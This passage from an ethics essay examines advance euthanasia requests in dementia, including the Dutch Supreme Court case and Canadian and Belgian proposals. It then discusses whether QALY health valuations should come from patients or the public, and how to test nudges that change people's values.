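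The law treats a refusal of treatment differently from a request for euthanasia. In England, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 makes a valid advance refusal binding on doctors unless the person has since done anything clearly inconsistent with it. Euthanasia requires a doctor to act, and even where it is legal, doctors may refuse.

### The Dutch case

Since 2002, Dutch law has allowed euthanasia based on a written request made earlier. In 2016, a geriatrician ended the life of a 74-year-old woman with Alzheimer's disease in a nursing home in The Hague, and became the first doctor charged under the law. Buijsen describes the case in *Mutatis mutandis … On Euthanasia and Advanced Dementia in the Netherlands*.

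The woman's mother had spent years in a nursing home with dementia, and the woman was determined to avoid that. Soon after her own diagnosis, she wrote that she wanted euthanasia while she was "still somewhat competent" and could no longer live at home with her husband. About a year before her death she changed this to "when I consider the time right", and added that it should happen at her request. At home she often said she wanted to die, "but not now". After she moved to the nursing home, her husband asked the geriatrician to act on the directive. One doctor found the woman cheerful, and when the geriatrician asked whether she wanted to die, she answered several times that things weren't that bad yet.

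The geriatrician consulted two independent doctors. She then put a sedative in the woman's coffee without telling her, though she had discussed this with the woman's husband and daughter. The woman drew back when the drip went in, and later woke and tried to sit up. Her family held her down while the geriatrician gave her the rest of the drug.

A regional review committee, one of five that check every case of euthanasia, found that the geriatrician had not met the legal requirements. It thought the two versions of the directive left real doubt about what the woman wanted, and that the doctor should have stopped when she resisted. A disciplinary board reprimanded the geriatrician, and an appeal board reduced this to a warning. The criminal court, however, found that she had acted with due care. In April 2020 the Dutch Supreme Court (2020) upheld that judgment and set out when a doctor may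 act on such a request:

- The patient must have asked in writing for euthanasia specifically for a time when advanced dementia leaves her unable to express her will. Doctors may interpret the wording in the light of other evidence about what she intended.
- She must be suffering unbearably with no prospect of improvement. Another illness will usually be the cause, but dementia alone can be enough.
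- The doctor should consult two independent doctors instead of the usual one.
- The doctor must not go ahead if the patient's words or behaviour show that her condition isn't the one she described in her request.
- If the patient may react unpredictably, the doctor may have reason to give her medication beforehand.

The Dutch Supreme Court also set aside the disciplinary warning, because the appeal board had wrongly assumed that there was no room to interpret the directive. The court's *Physician permitted to grant a written request for euthanasia* (2020) explains that neither ruling changed anything for the geriatrician, since the procurator general had brought both cases only to clarify the law.

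Under the court's test, what a patient says in advanced dementia counts as evidence of whether she has reached the state she once described, not as a new decision. The first disciplinary board's view was closer to Dresser's. It held that a patient with dementia can still refuse euthanasia later, and it objected that the geriatrician would have gone ahead even if the woman had said no. Buijsen argues that both Supreme Court rulings are fundamentally flawed.

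The ruling only partly supports Dworkin's view. If Margo had asked for euthanasia instead of refusing treatment, a Dutch doctor could not act on her request while she was happy, because she wouldn't be suffering unbearably. The earlier self must have asked and the later self must be suffering, so either self can prevent the euthanasia. With a weighted sum, a strong enough wish on one side could outweigh the other. Requiring both conditions is easier to defend for an irreversible act carried out by someone else, because it doesn't rely on the doctor's choice of weights.

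### Guidance and law since the ruling

The review committees changed four points of their code after the judgment. DutchNews (2021) reported that they said doctors have room to interpret a written request, are best placed to judge whether a patient with dementia is suffering unbearably, and need not agree the time of death with a patient who is no longer competent. It also reported that the Dutch medical association, the KNMG, had dropped its advice against performing euthanasia when communication was impossible. According to NL Times, the association still expects an independent doctor to try to talk to the patient about the request, and accepts a sedative beforehand only when there are signs that she may become upset or aggressive because she doesn't understand what is happening. The committees' current code, the RTE's *EuthanasieCode* (2026), lists its main changes since 2022, none of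 which concerns written directives or dementia.

Dutch doctors rarely perform euthanasia on the basis of an earlier written request. The health minister, Hermans (2026), in *Brief van de Minister van Volksgezondheid, Welzijn en Sport*, counts 10,341 reported cases of euthanasia in 2025. Of these, 499 involved some form of dementia, and in all but seven of those the patient could still decide. In questions published by the Staten-Generaal, members of parliament contrasted the six cases in 2024 that were based on an earlier written request with the large number of people who have made such requests.

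Canada may soon give the later self a stronger veto. BLG's *Bill C-41* (2026) describes a bill the government introduced in October 2026. A person with a diagnosis such as Alzheimer's could describe in advance the symptoms she expects to find intolerable. Doctors could act only if she later showed those symptoms repeatedly, had permanently lost the capacity to consent, and was suffering intolerably at the time. They would have to stop if she resisted through "words, sounds or gestures". If they were unsure whether she had resisted, they would have to wait 30 days before trying again. The woman in The Hague drew back and tried to sit up, so under this bill the geriatrician could hardly have continued.

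Western Standard's *Alberta rejects advance MAID requests as Liberals expand access* reports that the justice minister, when asked, said patients who meet the conditions in their directive but are content would not qualify. Each province would still decide whether to allow advance requests. Quebec has allowed them since October 2024 and had registered 3,463 by early October 2026, while Alberta bars them, according to CityNews' *Dementia doctors, provinces differ on question of advance consent in MAID* (2026).

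Supporters of advance requests argue that without them people die too soon. Someone who fears late-stage dementia may choose to die while she can still consent, and so lose months or years she would have enjoyed. Opponents doubt that people know what they are asking for. Catherine Ferrier, a doctor who has treated dementia patients for 42 years, told a parliamentary committee that these patients repeatedly rate their quality of life higher than their caregivers do, according to Western Standard's *Doctor 'alarmed' Liberal MAiD bill doesn't protect dementia patients*. The studies she cited included people with mild to moderate dementia, so they are weaker evidence about the late stage that most requests concern.

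Belgium is drafting similar rules, and its governing parties disagree about this conflict. The Brussels Times' *Belgian Christian Democrats ignite debate on euthenasia in advanced dementia cases* reports that the Christian Democrats want signs of resistance to stop the procedure. Their socialist partners want people who write a declaration to be confident that doctors will follow it. The two aims can't both be fully met, because a request that any later resistance can cancel gives its writer less assurance.

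### How a health condition gets a number

Health services also have to value lives that other people will lead. Many compare treatments using the *quality-adjusted life year*, or QALY, which multiplies the years a patient lives by a number that rates her health. Full health counts as 1, being dead counts as 0, and states that people consider worse than death get negative numbers.

The usual method begins with a questionnaire, the EQ-5D, in which patients report how much trouble they have with walking, washing and dressing, their usual activities, pain, and anxiety or depression. In a *time trade-off*, interviewers then describe health states like these to members of the public and ask how many years in full health would be as good as ten years in each. Someone who answers six gives the state a value of 0.6.

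Researchers derived a set of deductions from about 3,000 such interviews conducted in 1993, and British agencies have used them for decades. The deduction is 0.081 for any departure from full health, plus 0.069 for some trouble walking, 0.036 for some trouble with usual activities, 0.123 for moderate pain and 0.071 for moderate anxiety. A patient with all four problems who can still wash and dress therefore has a health state worth 1 − 0.38 = 0.62, and five years in that state equal 3.1 QALYs.

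In this method, patients describe their health and the public decides how bad it is. NICE, which advises the health service in England on which treatments to fund, requires this division, and most agencies that use QALYs do much the same. Sweden's pharmaceutical benefits agency, TLV, is an exception, as its guidelines have preferred valuations from people who have the condition.

The choice matters because patients often rate life with an illness higher than people imagining the illness do. Kidney patients rated life on dialysis 0.56, while people not on dialysis predicted 0.39. Patients learn to manage, take up activities they can still do, and think about their illness less over time. People imagining an illness tend to focus on what they would lose and on the shock of becoming ill. Patients may also lower their hopes, or use the scale differently because they compare themselves with sicker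 people.

Suppose an agency used these two figures as its values for dialysis. In December 2025 the British government announced that NICE's usual limit would rise from £20,000–£30,000 per QALY to £25,000–£35,000. The table uses £30,000 and ignores discounting.

| Treatment | Using the public's 0.39 | Using patients' 0.56 |
|---|---|---|
| Prevents ten years on dialysis, giving ten years in full health | 6.1 QALYs, worth up to £183,000 | 4.4 QALYs, worth up to £132,000 |
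| Adds ten years of life on dialysis | 3.9 QALYs, worth up to £117,000 | 5.6 QALYs, worth up to £168,000 |

Using patients' ratings therefore makes it more worthwhile to keep someone alive on dialysis and less worthwhile to spare her from needing it. An agency can't avoid this by using the public's figure for prevention and the patients' for survival. Keeping someone alive on dialysis for ten years would then count as 5.6 QALYs and sparing her the dialysis as another 6.1, for a total of 11.7, although ten years in full health are worth only 10.

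### Whose ratings should a health service use?

The main argument for using the public's ratings is that the public pays for health care. Taxpayers are also possible patients, so we can think of them as buying insurance while they are healthy, using the values they have at the time. Their ratings also prevent a health service from giving low priority to a disability on the ground that people get used to it. The argument for using patients' ratings is that patients know what the condition is like. If the public gives the condition a lower rating because of projection bias, it is misjudging what the insurance is meant to cover.

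Dolan and Kahneman (2008), in *Interpretations of Utility and Their Implications for the Valuation of Health*, are dissatisfied with both. They argue that a time trade-off makes anyone who answers it, patient or not, concentrate on the health problem, which takes up much less of a patient's attention in ordinary life. They would rather base the numbers on experienced utility, measured by people's reports of how they feel from day to day. Riis and colleagues (2005) show how much difference this could make. They had dialysis patients and healthy people record their moods several times a day for a week. The patients' moods were about as good as those of the healthy people, who had expected life on dialysis to be much more miserable.

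If mood were all that counted, preventing kidney failure would be worth little except for the years of life it saved. Most patients wouldn't accept that. *Misremembering Colostomies?* (Smith et al., 2006) compared people who had a colostomy, an opening in the abdomen through which waste leaves the body, with people whose colostomy had been reversed. The two groups were about equally happy. But current patients would have given up part of their remaining lives to be rid of the colostomy, and former patients would have given up more than twice as much to avoid having one again. Former patients may have forgotten how well they had coped, or they may care about things that a mood diary leaves out, such as freedom and dignity. So even someone who thinks that only patients' own values should count has to choose between their moods and their preferences, and between the preferences of current and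 former patients.

A kidney patient can refuse dialysis if she thinks it isn't worth having, but a funding decision based on other people's ratings doesn't need her consent. Unlike Margo, she can still speak for herself, so an agency that uses the public's ratings can't claim that nobody could ask her. It can argue only that a fair budget has to treat all patients by one standard. Whoever picks the ratings may also choose them to get a particular result. A government that wants to save money could cite patients' high ratings of their own lives when refusing to fund a cure, then cite the public's lower ratings when refusing to fund treatment that would prolong those lives. An agency can guard against this by fixing one set of values before it knows which treatments it will assess.

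### Nudges that create their own approval

Governments also influence choices that people make for themselves. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein define a *nudge* as a way of presenting options that predictably changes what people choose without removing any option or making it much more expensive. Examples are putting fruit at eye level in a canteen and enrolling workers in a pension unless they opt out. In *Nudge* (2008), they argue that a nudge should make the people it affects better off "as judged by themselves".

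The standard that a nudge should make people better off, as judged by themselves, is easy to apply to a satnav, because the driver wants to reach the same place before and after she hears the directions. L. A. Paul and Sunstein's *"As Judged By Themselves"* (2019) discusses nudges towards experiences that change a person's values. A person may approve of such a nudge afterwards only because it gave her the values by which she approves of it.

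Suppose Aneri's city has a careers service that books undecided applicants onto a training course, and they can switch courses with one click. The city is short of police officers, so it makes police training the default. Aneri would come to prefer whichever job she took, so she would be glad of this nudge if it led her into the police, and just as glad of one that led her into conservation. Both defaults pass the test if it is applied to her later preferences, so the test doesn't help the city choose between them.

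The city could instead use what Aneri thinks beforehand as the test. She now prefers conservation, so police training would fail this test. But the test would rule out any nudge towards a life that a person doesn't yet value, however much she would come to love it.

In *Nudging for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2022) proposes a test based on his account of how people should make such choices for themselves. The city should consider the aggregate of a person's utilities, including those she has before the nudge and those she would have after it. For Aneri, police training passes only if her later self gets more than 0.8 of the weight. Her later approval counts, but it justifies the nudge only if it outweighs her present reluctance. This seems the right way to treat approval that the nudge itself helped to produce.

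The test is much harder for a city to apply than for Aneri, because one default affects many people. Imagine 1,000 applicants with her ratings, of whom 200 would give their later selves a weight of 0.9 and 800 a weight of 0.5. Police work beats conservation by 0.5 for each of the 200 but trails it by 1.5 for each of the 800. If the default moved everyone, the total gain would be 100 and the total loss 1,200, so the city should not use it. In practice, the city wouldn't know any of these numbers. It could avoid guessing by asking applicants to pick a course instead of setting a default, though some course would still have to come first on the list.

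Unlike Margo, the applicants can still decide, so the city can tell them what it is doing and why. This matters because people usually complain about a bad policy afterwards, but they won't if the policy has made them content. An official who wants more police officers could also give later selves a weight of 0.85 and declare that the nudge had passed. Aneri may reasonably choose that weight for herself, but the city stands to gain from it, so the city should have to show that applicants would choose the same weight. One-click switching protects Aneri only until her values change, because she will no longer want to switch after that.
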